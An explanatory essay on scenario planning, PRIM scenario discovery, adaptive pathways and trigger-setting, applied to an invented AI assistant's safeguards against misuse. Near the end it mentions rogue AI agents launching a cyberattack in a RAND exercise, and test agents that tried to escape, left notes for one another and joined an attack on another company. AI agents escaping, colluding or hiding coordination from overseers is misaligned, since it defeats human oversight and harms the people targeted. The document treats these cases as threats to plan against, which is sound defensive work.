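A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, without claiming that it will. The strategist Herman Kahn and his colleagues at RAND chose the word to "deglamorize the concept", he explained in a 1979 passage quoted in The Honest Broker's *Hits and Misses* (2025). Kahn thought of a scenario as a more or less imaginative sequence of events that give context to one another.

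According to *The Scenario Culture* (2019), scenarios differ from forecasts because planners build them on plausible assumptions instead of extrapolating from the past. Stress tests, which people often confuse with scenarios, cover only extreme cases. Central banks use both scenarios and statistical forecasts. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scenarios provide narratives without probabilities, while the forecasts provide probabilities with little economic explanation.

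A forecast for the AI assistant might give a 30 percent chance that users will learn by May to split their requests. In a scenario, planners would assume that users do learn this and trace the consequences until the developer installs a new filter in November. A worst case might be that every criminal gang in the country does it on the first day.

Plans often fail in futures that are not extreme. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed because its crew left it running for four days. A tester looking for worst cases might have tried faster missiles and never thought to test how long the system could run.

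### Four stories on a grid

The older way of writing scenarios spread from government planning to business. Royal Dutch Shell was the first company reported to use it, in the late 1960s, and its response to the 1973 oil crisis drew other companies' attention. By 1981, 38 percent of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenarios, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014).

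*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario planning procedure. Planners start with a question, such as how people will misuse the assistant over the next three years. They list the forces that could affect the answer and draw diagrams of how these forces influence one another. For each group of forces, they describe the two most extreme outcomes they find plausible. They then choose the two groups with the most uncertainty and impact, use them as the axes of a two-by-two grid, and write a story for each of the four squares.

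The assistant's developer might draw a two-by-two grid of scenarios based on how fast abilities grow and whether attackers share their jailbreaks. In one scenario, abilities grow quickly and a forum publishes a new jailbreak every week. Managers can remember and argue about four scenarios, but a thousand would be too many.

But planners have to choose which two uncertainties form the sides of the grid. Ten uncertainties make 45 possible pairs, and the pair that would break the plan may not be the one they find most interesting. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a university lecture, notes that people often see traditional scenarios as arbitrary or biased, and that it is hard to choose a few relevant ones in advance.

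Planners can at least check whether their scenarios are varied enough. *A history of futures*, a review of scenarios in Dutch water policy, looked at how many scenarios each study used, how widely their outcomes ranged, and whether they included abrupt surprises or only gradual trends. It also distinguished scenarios that describe a single moment from those that describe the path to it. The path matters for safeguards because a scenario that described the assistant only in December would show a repaired filter but omit the six months in which users could get around it.

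### A thousand futures instead of four

In Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts choose scenarios after testing the plan. They simulate the plan in many futures, find the conditions under which it fails, revise it, and compare what the revision improves with what it makes worse. They begin by agreeing with the decision-makers on four lists, shown here with invented entries for the assistant.

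| List | What goes in it | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Conditions the developer can't predict | Time for abilities to double (2 to 11 months), time for a safeguard update to reach every customer (5 to 130 days), time to find a new jailbreak (15 minutes to 10 hours) |
| Levers | Choices open to the developer | Filters, reviewers, limits on access |
| Relationships | Equations that turn conditions and choices into results | How many harmful requests get through, and how much damage each does |
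| Measures | Results that people care about | Total loss, with anything above 15 counted as failure |

Here, a doubling of abilities means that the assistant can finish programming tasks that take a person twice as long. Updates can be slow because business customers test each new version before they accept it.

Suppose the developer tests the broad safeguards from the loss table. A computer draws 1,000 combinations of conditions, spread evenly over the three ranges, and calculates the loss in each. The plan fails in 200 of them.

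OSeMOSYS-RDM's *PRIM Analysis*, a guide to software for energy planners, describes a setting that selects every result above the 75th percentile. This helps planners find what makes costs high, but if those results count as failures, every plan fails in a quarter of its futures, however good it is. A developer who wants to know whether a plan is acceptable should define failure by a fixed limit, which the software also allows.

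### How PRIM draws a box around the failures

A list of 200 futures in which a plan fails is too long to use, so scenario discovery looks for a few conditions that most of them share. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting scenarios as defined by a policy's failure to meet its goals.

The most common algorithm is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with a box that contains all 1,000 futures. For each uncertainty, it tries cutting off a thin slice of futures at the low end and, separately, one at the high end, so three uncertainties give six candidate boxes. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a tool for exploring transport models, PRIM keeps the candidate with the greatest relative improvement in the outcomes of interest, here failures. It then repeats this from the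 smaller box until it meets a stopping rule.

Suppose each slice is a tenth of the remaining futures. The 100 futures with the slowest growth in abilities include 2 failures, and the 100 with the fastest growth include 60. Removing the slow ones leaves 198 failures in 900 futures, which raises the failure rate from 20 to 22 percent. Removing the fast ones would lower the rate to about 16 percent. If removing any of the other four slices wouldn't raise the rate more, PRIM removes the slow ones. The method is called patient because it makes small cuts, so that one bad cut can't discard too many failures.

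Sixteen such cuts would leave about 185 futures. The analyst then rounds the limits to numbers that people can remember and gets this box: abilities double in under 5 months, and safeguard updates take over 60 days. It holds 180 futures, and the plan fails in 150 of them. Two fractions describe how good the box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures = 150 ÷ 200 = 75%

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box = 150 ÷ 180 = 83%

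Coverage and density are equivalent to a malware detector's recall and precision. Low coverage means the box misses many failures, and low density means it includes many futures in which the plan works. Raising one usually lowers the other.

| Conditions | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Abilities double in under 8 months | 660 | 190 | 95% | 29% |
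| Abilities double in under 5 months | 330 | 165 | 83% | 50% |
| The same, and updates take over 60 days | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| The same, and a jailbreak takes under 6 hours to find | 100 | 96 | 48% | 96% |

With fast growth alone, the plan fails in no more than half of the futures, but slow updates combined with fast growth make failure a serious danger. Adding the third condition raises the share of failures in the box but drops more than a quarter of all the failures from it, so the developer would probably stop at two. PRIM can then search the 820 futures outside the box for a second pattern among the remaining 50 failures.

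Results from real models can be less tidy. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for free modelling software, runs PRIM on 882 simulated cases, 89 of which are of interest. The first box reported has a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 51 percent, so it holds 45 cases, all of interest. But it restricts six uncertainties. A committee will struggle to remember six conditions, and with only 45 cases, some of the conditions may be due to chance. The analyst can drop each condition in turn to see whether the density falls, and test the box on a fresh set of simulated futures.

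A box also has straight sides, which may not match the shape of the dangerous region. Suppose the danger depends on how much abilities grow between updates. With updates every 60 days and abilities doubling every five months, abilities grow by about 0.4 of a doubling between updates. With updates every 45 days and abilities doubling every two months, they grow by about 0.75 of a doubling. The second future is more dangerous, yet it falls outside the box. An analyst who suspects this problem can add the ratio of update interval to doubling time as a variable and run PRIM again.

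Neither the 20 percent failure rate nor the 83 percent density is the probability that the plan will fail. If the analysts had let the doubling time range up to 20 months instead of 11, half of the simulated futures would have had slower growth than any in the original set. If the plan had worked in all of those, the failure rate would have fallen to about 10 percent, although the plan would be no safer. The density of the box would have barely changed, because the futures inside it would have been much the same. The conditions that define a box are therefore more trustworthy than the share of futures in which a plan fails.

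### Revising the plan

The developer can use the box to decide what to change. It can't do much about how fast AI abilities grow in general, but it can help customers test updates faster. In the 150 simulated futures with fast growth and updates within 60 days, the plan failed in 15, or 10 percent. If faster updates brought the 180 futures in the box down to the same rate, about 18 of them would still fail. Adding the 50 failures outside the box gives a total of about 68, instead of 200.

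The developer still has to run the revised plan through the simulation, because the cost of faster updates could push the loss over the limit in futures where it was barely acceptable. The new run may also reveal a different weakness. Some analyses take several rounds, and some end without a plan that works in most futures.

Suppose faster updates add 1 to the loss in every future outside the box and reduce the average loss inside it from 18 to 10, with their cost included. If p is the chance that the real future falls inside the box, the updates are worthwhile on average when 8p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 11 percent. As with hiring reviewers, managers only have to agree on whether p is above or below this figure. RDM uses probabilities only at this stage, after the analysis has shown which ones affect the decision. Managers who care more about the largest regret than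 the average can compare the plans by their largest regret instead.

### Whether scenarios change decisions

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports the most direct test of scenarios against forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. They all used a computer tool to explore many options, but the tool gave some of them scenarios and others forecasts. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainties, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures.

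That explanation weakens the result somewhat. People who concentrate on the worst futures will choose more cautious plans whether or not caution is justified, and with a good forecast, a less cautious plan might have been better. An early project description from Columbia Climate School proposed a harder test. The model would contain an adaptive strategy that met the participants' conflicting goals but was not among the initial options, and the researchers would measure how often people found it. The published finding about which strategies people chose does not show that scenarios help people invent a better one.

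Phadnis and colleagues worked with experts making real decisions. At three workshops for American transport agencies, executives and planners judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario, and in the afternoon everyone discussed all the scenarios.

At the third workshop, 27 experts each chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. Beforehand, 65 percent of their 351 answers favoured the least flexible option, committing to specific projects. Afterwards, 50 percent did, and support for a more flexible option had risen from 12 to 23 percent.

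This evidence is useful because the experts were the kind of people who make such decisions. But there was no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.

The other two workshops tested whether scenarios make experts less confident, which is one of the main reasons people give for using them. Experts' confidence did not fall. At the second, average confidence was 81.1 percent before and 81.4 percent after, even though 69 percent of the individual judgements changed.

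Experts who saw only one scenario tended to shift towards investments that suited it. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 percent of all changes. A developer that shows its board a single vivid story about AI misuse may therefore get approval for whatever safeguard fits that story. Experts who had been certain at the start changed only 37 percent of their judgements, compared with 71 percent overall, so the people who most need to reconsider may be the least likely to do so.

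The wording of the task matters too. Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and gave them diagrams of what drives COVID-19 deaths and house prices. They then asked the participants for a high and a low value for a date within the next year. They asked some for "surprising" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "probable" ones. This table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

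| Word in the instructions | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

For house prices, asking for surprising values roughly doubled the gap. The COVID-19 result is much weaker because it depends on the group with the simple diagram, whose answers varied so widely that a few enormous ones probably produced most of the average. With the complex diagram, asking for plausible values gave a slightly wider gap than asking for surprising ones.

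Overall, the word "plausible" widened people's estimates little more than "probable" did. This is a problem for the grid method, which asks for extreme but plausible outcomes and is supposed to take planners beyond what they already expect. The assistant's developer could instead ask its staff which attack would surprise them most. However, the experiment's participants worked alone for about 20 minutes on subjects outside their expertise, and it measured the width of their estimates, not their accuracy.

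### What nobody has tested

Most of the evidence for scenario planning is anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario called "Brave New World", about a deregulated global market, convinced managers at UPS to invest in retail locations. The story shows that a scenario can change a decision, but not that it led to a better one.

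Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, call experiments on scenario planning extremely rare. Researchers have counted 23 ways to create scenarios and tested few of them. In an influential early experiment by Paul Schoemaker, business students gave wider ranges for their estimates after using scenarios. Schoemaker thought this was because a detailed story makes an unlikely outcome seem more probable, but two later groups of researchers, including Derbyshire's, looked for that effect and didn't find it. In another early experiment, which had a control group, scenarios made psychology students more confident.

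Nobody has shown that planning with scenarios makes organisations do better. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may just have more money to spend on planners. It is also unclear how long a workshop's effects last, or whether repeated use, as at Shell, works differently from a single day. A developer has fair reason to expect that scenarios will make its staff consider more flexible plans, but much less reason to expect those plans to prevent more harm.

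### Exercises and models for AI

RAND's Day After AGI exercises use scenarios to study how the US government might respond to advanced AI. Participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The participants had to work out what was happening, discuss possible responses and recommend one.

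They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so one of their main demands was the ability to identify the attacker quickly. Many thought that current capabilities were inadequate, and that if the attacker was a rogue AI, it might have spread too far for any response to work. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

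An exercise like this is good at exposing missing information and plans, because people have to act as if the event were happening. A written policy could call for "a firm response to the attacker" without anyone noticing that the officials had different attackers in mind. But four runs of one story can't show how often a response would succeed or which other conditions would defeat it. Participants were also likely to ask for more preparation after spending a session on a disaster they were unprepared for.

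Simulation could help with those other conditions. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces these methods to AI governance researchers and argues for simulating social and technical systems together to find robust policies. Nobody seems to have published a working model yet that searches for the futures in which an AI policy or a set of safeguards fails, although the software is free and researchers in water and energy planning use it regularly.

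The main difficulty is probably the list of relationships. A reservoir model can use well-tested equations for how rain becomes river flow, but no such equation exists for how a government reacts to an AI accident, or how many criminals switch to another model after a filter improves. Analysts can treat the form of the equation as one more uncertainty, but if almost any relationship is possible, almost any plan will fail somewhere and the search will find no useful pattern.

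A narrower model would be easier to build. The earlier example about patching jailbreaks already amounts to one:

attacker's search time = hours to find a jailbreak × number of jailbreaks needed

The number of jailbreaks an attacker needs is the total number of answers they want divided by the number one jailbreak yields before the next patch, rounded up. A developer could include the delay before it notices a jailbreak as another input, run thousands of combinations in an afternoon, and look for the ranges of inputs in which the search time drops below a working week. The result would cover only one safeguard, but the developer could check most of the inputs against its own records.

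### Threats the builders left out

The main objection to this approach is that a simulation can't reveal a threat its builders left out. Suppose OpenAI had simulated its ExploitGym tests in 2025, treating each agent as a separate program with a small probability of trying to escape. Even a million runs would not have shown 700 agents joining an attack on another company, because the simulation included no way for agents to recruit one another. The large number of runs might even have made the staff more confident.

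Some analysts respond by adding an "other" category to their list of threats. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that acknowledging unknown threats doesn't stop them from being a surprise, and that planners should try to identify as many of them as possible.

A red team can help with that, because any way it finds to defeat the plan becomes a new uncertainty in the model. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents leaving notes for one another in May 2026, so a red team with access to those logs could have proposed the missing mechanism. But a red team made up of the model's builders, or people with the same training, will probably overlook the same things.

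Analysts can also build several models with conflicting assumptions about how the world works. In one, agents might act independently, while in another, each agent that misbehaves makes its neighbours more likely to misbehave. This helps only if the models are really different. The 100 climate models described earlier were not, because they all took the cost of cutting emissions from the same source. If several AI policy groups adapted the same model, they would all inherit its omissions, and their plans could fail together.

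RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* describes two experiments, one of which began without an analytical model. It used a list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another, compiled by a single analyst and a brainstorming group. This avoids relying on equations that nobody trusts. The method can produce unexpected combinations of the listed conditions, but it can't add conditions missing from the list.

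Simulating failures without specifying their causes avoids the problem more effectively. The assistant's developer could add a variable for the number of days, from 0 to 60, on which the filter stops nothing. If the plan fails whenever that number exceeds ten, the developer knows it needs a second safeguard or a way to restore the first within ten days. The developer doesn't need to know whether the cause will be a jailbreak, a software fault or a dishonest employee.

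Somebody has to decide which parts of a plan can fail and which can fail together. If a developer considers only futures in which its filter and its account checks fail separately, it will conclude that each protects against the loss of the other. The search should therefore include futures in which several safeguards fail on the same day, even if nobody can explain how that would happen.

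## Adaptive plans, signposts and triggers

A developer that knows which conditions would break its plan can guard against all of them now or wait to see which ones occur. An adaptive plan is meant to make waiting safe. The developer does what is clearly needed today, monitors those conditions, and prepares further protections that start when a measurement reaches a set value. This can take far fewer resources than guarding against everything at once, but only works if the warning comes early enough for the next protection to be effective.

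### What a plan takes for granted

RAND developed a method of this kind for the US Army, which wanted to plan up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends, but this became much less useful when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) instead starts from an organisation's existing plans and identifies the assumptions they depend on.

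In their method, an assumption is important if planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. Dewar calls such assumptions load-bearing in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. Few organisations write all of them down, so planners have to look for them in documents and interviews. They then ask which ones could fail within the planning period. To show that an assumption could fail, they only need to name a plausible event that would make it false, without estimating a probability.

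For each load-bearing assumption that could fail, planners look for signposts, events or thresholds that show whether the assumption still holds. They also choose shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Hedging actions take the most imagination to devise. Dewar and colleagues suggest describing a believable world in which the assumption has already failed, working out how the organisation would respond there, and asking what it should do now to keep that response possible.

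This method might have caught the failure of the Patriot battery at Dhahran. The load-bearing assumption was that crews would never run the system for long. Hours since the last restart would have been a good signpost, and a restart would have been the shaping action.

Dewar and colleagues admit that they can't prove the method works. No short-term test can show that a planning method is effective, and following one plan for years can't show it either unless somebody runs a competing plan alongside it. They propose asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure they call it a success. This is a weak test, since the Army's planners presumably found extrapolating trends useful too.

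### Three assumptions behind the assistant

Most of the assumptions the AI assistant's developer makes don't need a signpost. The developer expects more homework questions every September, but if it is wrong, a few support staff will have less work that month. It also relies on ransomware staying illegal, which matters a great deal, but nobody can name a plausible event that would change that. Three other assumptions do need signposts, because the plan depends on them and they could fail.

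| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant only writes text, and a person does everything else | Outside programmers build tools that run its code automatically | Share of requests that come from such tools | Review new tools before giving them access | Build a switch that cuts off tools but leaves the chat window working |
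| An expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak | Better attack software cuts this to 15 minutes | Hours that hired testers need each month | Close accounts after repeated failed attempts | Prepare identity checks for all customers |
| Small firms' software gets prompt security fixes | The maker of an accounting program stops issuing them | Days between the report of a flaw and its repair | Report flaws to the maker and press for repairs | Test a stricter filter for scripts that look for unrepaired flaws |

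Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous and not the product of an attempt to mislead. The number of blocked requests is free to count but meets neither requirement, because attackers can lower it by avoiding the filter. Hiring testers every month costs money, but attackers can't easily influence the testers' results.

Flood-defence planners have thought harder than most about what to monitor. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes environment signposts, such as sea level, from performance signposts, such as flood damage. Environment signposts are closer to the source of the change, so they often give an earlier and clearer signal. Many factors affect performance signposts, but officials may find them more convincing because they measure the harm the plan is meant to prevent.

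For the assistant, the testers' hours are an environment signpost and the number of ransomware victims is a performance signpost. The developer needs both. The testers' hours give an earlier warning, but a board that ignores a fall from seven hours to four may still pay attention when a dental practice loses its files.

### Tipping points and pathways

Assumption-Based Planning protects one basic plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planners who expect every measure to stop working eventually and want to plan what will replace it. A measure reaches an "adaptation tipping point" when conditions change so that it no longer meets its objectives. The date when this happens is the measure's "sell-by date", and it differs from one scenario to another. For example, a dike may be high enough until the sea has risen by a metre, which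 could happen in 2070 or 2130.

The planners then draw a diagram like a metro map, with time or changing conditions along the bottom. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show which other measures could take over. A route from left to right is a pathway. In an example from the 2013 paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and there are four possible replacements. Measures A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario, and measure C does so in all but one. Measure B lasts only about five years.

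The map shows what a cheap first step commits people to. Buyers of B will soon have to pay for another measure as well, even though B might look attractive on a five-year budget. The map can also show lock-in, where one measure removes the routes to others. If the assistant's developer published the model's weights, the developer would lose every later option on the assistant's map, from better filters to restricted access.

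A tipping point is when a measure fails, so work on its replacement has to start earlier. Planners count back from the tipping point by the lead time, which is how long the replacement takes to study, approve, build and put into effect. This gives the last safe moment to decide, so the trigger must come no later than that.

### The Thames plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which the British government approved in 2012, covers the walls, gates and movable barrier that protect London from tidal floods. According to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a review by England's Environment Agency, planners assumed that the sea would rise 90 centimetres by 2100 but designed the plan to cope with up to 2.7 metres. Defences built only for 90 centimetres could leave London exposed, but building for 2.7 metres at once could waste a great deal of money.

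The plan therefore schedules improvements to the existing defences and postpones the choice of a replacement for the Thames Barrier. Ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and buildings on the floodplain, show whether the schedule still makes sense. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a check of the indicators every five years and a full update of the plan every ten.

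The ten-year check in 2021 found that sea-level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the last few decades and that climate change was making defences deteriorate faster, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) put the possible rise at up to 1.15 metres, more than the 90 centimetres in the original plan.

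In its 2023 update to the plan, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for adapting the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing what will protect London at the end of the century from 2050 to 2040. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* confirms that every option for replacing the barrier remains open.

This is evidence that monitoring can change a large public plan, even when that means spending money sooner. It is much weaker evidence that adaptive planning protects people better, because there is no second London with a fixed plan for comparison. The hardest test will come when a government has to choose and pay for a replacement for the barrier. The Environment Agency owns only 12 percent of the estuary's flood defences, so carrying out even a timely decision will depend on other owners. The assistant's developer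 has a similar problem with business customers who are slow to install safeguard updates.

The Thames timetable, with five years between checks, would be too slow for AI. A threat that doubles every four months would double 15 times in that gap, growing more than 32,000-fold.

### A decade of pathways

The main assessment of how adaptive pathways have worked comes partly from people who invented them. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers and drew on their own experience and that of other practitioners. They report that the approach gave officials more confidence to act despite uncertainty and helped them notice choices that would close off later options. In South Australia, local officials and residents worried less once they saw that they didn't have to make every investment immediately.

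But few pathways anywhere have been fully implemented. The review attributes this to planning rules designed for a fixed plan, officials who don't want to leave builders uncertain about future conditions, developers who want quick profits, and politicians with short terms in office. It also found much less work on monitoring than on mapping pathways. Only 18 of the papers identified indicators to monitor, and only 13 defined trigger values, which specify when to take the next measure.

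Some people concluded from adaptive planning exercises that they should commit now rather than adapt later. In one case, participants understood the uncertainty about sea level better afterwards but used it to justify a fixed solution, partly because they doubted that anyone could enforce a promise to act decades later. Residents near New Zealand's Hutt River asked for homes to be moved away from the river soon, because money was available at the time and might not be later. Both groups had a good point, because a plan to act later depends on the future budget and the people who will control it.

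### How early the trigger has to be

Suppose a threat has size T when it reaches the trigger and doubles every D months. The response takes effect after a lead time of L months, and by then the threat has grown to T × 2^(L/D). If the developer can tolerate a threat no larger than M, it needs T × 2^(L/D) ≤ M. The highest safe trigger is therefore

T = M × 2^(−L/D)

The trigger is half the tolerable limit if the lead time equals the doubling time, and a quarter of the limit if the lead time is twice the doubling time.

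In the earlier example, the attacker needed 20 jailbreaks to keep misusing the assistant under daily patching. Suppose the developer decides that patching is no longer a serious obstacle once someone can find all 20 in a 40-hour week. Each jailbreak now takes seven hours to find, so an attacker can find about 5.7 a week, or 29 percent of that limit. The developer plans to respond by checking every customer's identity, which would take six months from the day the trigger is reached, including the time needed to notice that it has been reached.

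| Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the limit | Jailbreaks a week at the trigger | When the developer has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 55% | 11.0 | In about 6.7 months |
| 4 months | 35% | 7.1 | In about five weeks |
| 89 days | 24% | 4.8 | About three weeks ago |

The same measurement can therefore mean that the developer has half a year to spare or is already late. Underestimating the doubling time is also less dangerous than overestimating it. If the developer plans for seven months and the threat doubles every four, identity checks arrive when the threat is 56 percent over the limit. If it plans for 89 days and the true figure is seven months, the checks arrive about eight months early, which annoys customers and loses sales but doesn't help an attacker.

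Infrequent measurement has the same effect as a slower response. If testers report every three months, the threat may have passed the trigger almost three months before anyone knows. With a four-month doubling time, adding those three months to the lead time lowers the trigger from 35 to 21 percent.

The developer can wait longer before involving customers if it splits the response into two stages. Suppose that, of the six months, writing and testing the identity checks takes four and putting customers through them takes two. With a doubling time of four months, the developer can start programming at 35 percent of the limit and wait until 71 percent before it asks customers for anything. If the threat stops growing in between, the developer has wasted some programmers' time but hasn't driven any customers away.

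The formula applies only to steady exponential growth. For a threat that grows by a fixed amount each month, the trigger is the limit minus the product of that amount and the lead time in months. A sudden jump may come without warning at any trigger value.

### Where the doubling times come from

The three doubling times in the table come from measurements of AI ability, because nobody has measured how fast the threat to this imaginary assistant grows. METR tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

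Newer estimates put the doubling time at more than 89 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires the model to succeed 80 percent of the time. Four months is a reasonable central figure, but a cautious developer would also check what happens at 89 days.

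The measure is also reaching its upper limit. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it had already put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. A developer that uses this measure as its only signpost may be unable to track the trend just when its trigger is close.

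A more basic problem is that task length doesn't measure threat. A model that can work for twice as long doesn't necessarily help a thief steal twice as much. The danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how well its safeguards hold and how quickly potential victims repair their software. The danger could grow faster than the time horizon if a free tool gave thousands of novices the same ability in one week. It could grow more slowly, or shrink, if defenders used the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them.

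A developer with no test history of its own can use the published doubling times to choose a first trigger. After a year of monthly tests, it should rely mainly on the rate at which its own testers are getting faster.

### False alarms and late detection

Because signposts fluctuate, the developer needs to detect real changes without restricting customers needlessly after every bad week or acting late because it waited for certainty. A cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page described in 1954, does this by adding up small excesses across several weeks.

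Suppose the developer normally finds about 50 accounts a week that send strings of reworded requests, with a standard deviation of 10. It wants to notice a lasting rise to 60. Let x(t) be the count in week t. The detector keeps a running total S that starts at zero:

S(t) = the larger of 0 and S(t − 1) + x(t) − 55

The 55 is halfway between the normal average and the average the developer wants to detect. The total falls back towards zero in ordinary weeks and climbs during a lasting rise. If the weekly counts are 52, 61, 58, 66, 57 and 63, the totals are 0, 6, 9, 20, 22 and 30. An alarm set at 30 sounds in the sixth week, although no single week looked very unusual.

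Setting the alarm level to produce fewer false alarms also delays the detection of real changes. These figures come from a standard approximation that assumes the weekly counts are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing a rise to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 months | 4.4 weeks |
| 30 | 2.3 years | 6.4 weeks |
| 40 | 6.5 years | 8.3 weeks |
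| 50 | 18 years | 10.3 weeks |

Each step up in the table adds two weeks of delay but roughly triples the time between false alarms. The detector also does much better than a rule that uses only one week of data at a time. An alarm that sounded whenever a single week reached 80 would give a false alarm about once in 14 years but take about 44 weeks to detect the rise to 60.

The weeks a detector takes to raise an alarm count towards the lead time. A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but lengthens this delay, so the trigger has to be set lower. If the response takes six months and the threat doubles every four, an alarm level of 30 lowers the safe trigger from 35 to 27 percent of the limit, and a level of 50 lowers it to 23 percent.

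In the Netherlands, a group of ten experts called the Signal Group looks for changes that would affect the Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. Haasnoot and colleagues tested some of its possible signposts on simulated weather. In a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100, half of the simulations showed a statistically clear rise in the yearly shortage of rain by a date between about 2025 and 2035. A clear change in average summer river flow took about ten years longer to appear. Trends in extreme floods are hard to detect in time because such floods are so rare, so the programme can watch average flows instead.

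Serious misuse of an AI model is rare, so a developer that waits for a trend in serious cases will act too late. More frequent events, such as failed attempts and near misses, will show a trend sooner, if they rise and fall with the serious cases.

Haasnoot and colleagues also suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. They call a signal strong if the chance of seeing such data without a real trend is below 5 percent, moderate if it is 5 to 15 percent, and weak if it is 15 to 25 percent. A weak signal is enough to start research or preparation, while a large investment normally needs a strong one. They make an exception for flood defences that take 20 to 30 years to build, because waiting for a strong signal could be more dangerous than acting on a weak one. The programme followed this approach when it received early signs that the sea might rise faster than its scenarios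 assumed, commissioning more research but keeping its timetable.

### An adaptive plan in the loss table

An adaptive plan adds a fourth option to the earlier loss table, which compared tuned safeguards, broad safeguards and restricted access in three futures. The developer starts with tuned safeguards, monitors its signposts and prepares to tighten filters or restrict access if a trigger is reached. Monitoring and preparation add 1 to the loss if the forecast holds.

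| Plan | Forecast holds | Attackers adapt | Abilities jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safeguards | 6 | 8 | 18 | 5 |
| Adaptive plan, signal works | 3 | 11 | 17 | 4 |
| Adaptive plan, jump missed | 3 | 11 | 31 | 18 |

If the signal works, the adaptive plan is close to the best plan in every future, though never the best itself. Its regrets are 1, 3 and 4, so under the minimax regret rule, it replaces broad safeguards as the best choice. If the developer misses the jump, the loss is 31, slightly worse than with tuned safeguards alone, because the monitoring added to the loss without helping.

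Let m be the chance of missing the signal when abilities jump. The adaptive plan's average loss in that future is 17 + 14m, which exceeds the loss of 18 under broad safeguards once m is above 1/14, or about 7 percent. Keeping m below that threshold is difficult when the change is sudden. Reporting the regret of 4 without mentioning m assumes that the signal is never missed.

The answer changes when all three futures are weighted by the earlier odds of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The adaptive plan's expected loss is then 4.9 + 0.7m. Even if the developer always misses the jump, its expected loss is 5.6, compared with 6.9 for broad safeguards. A developer that trusts those odds and cares only about average loss should therefore prefer the adaptive plan to broad safeguards, however bad the alarm is. The adaptive plan does no better than tuned safeguards, though, whose expected loss is 4.9.

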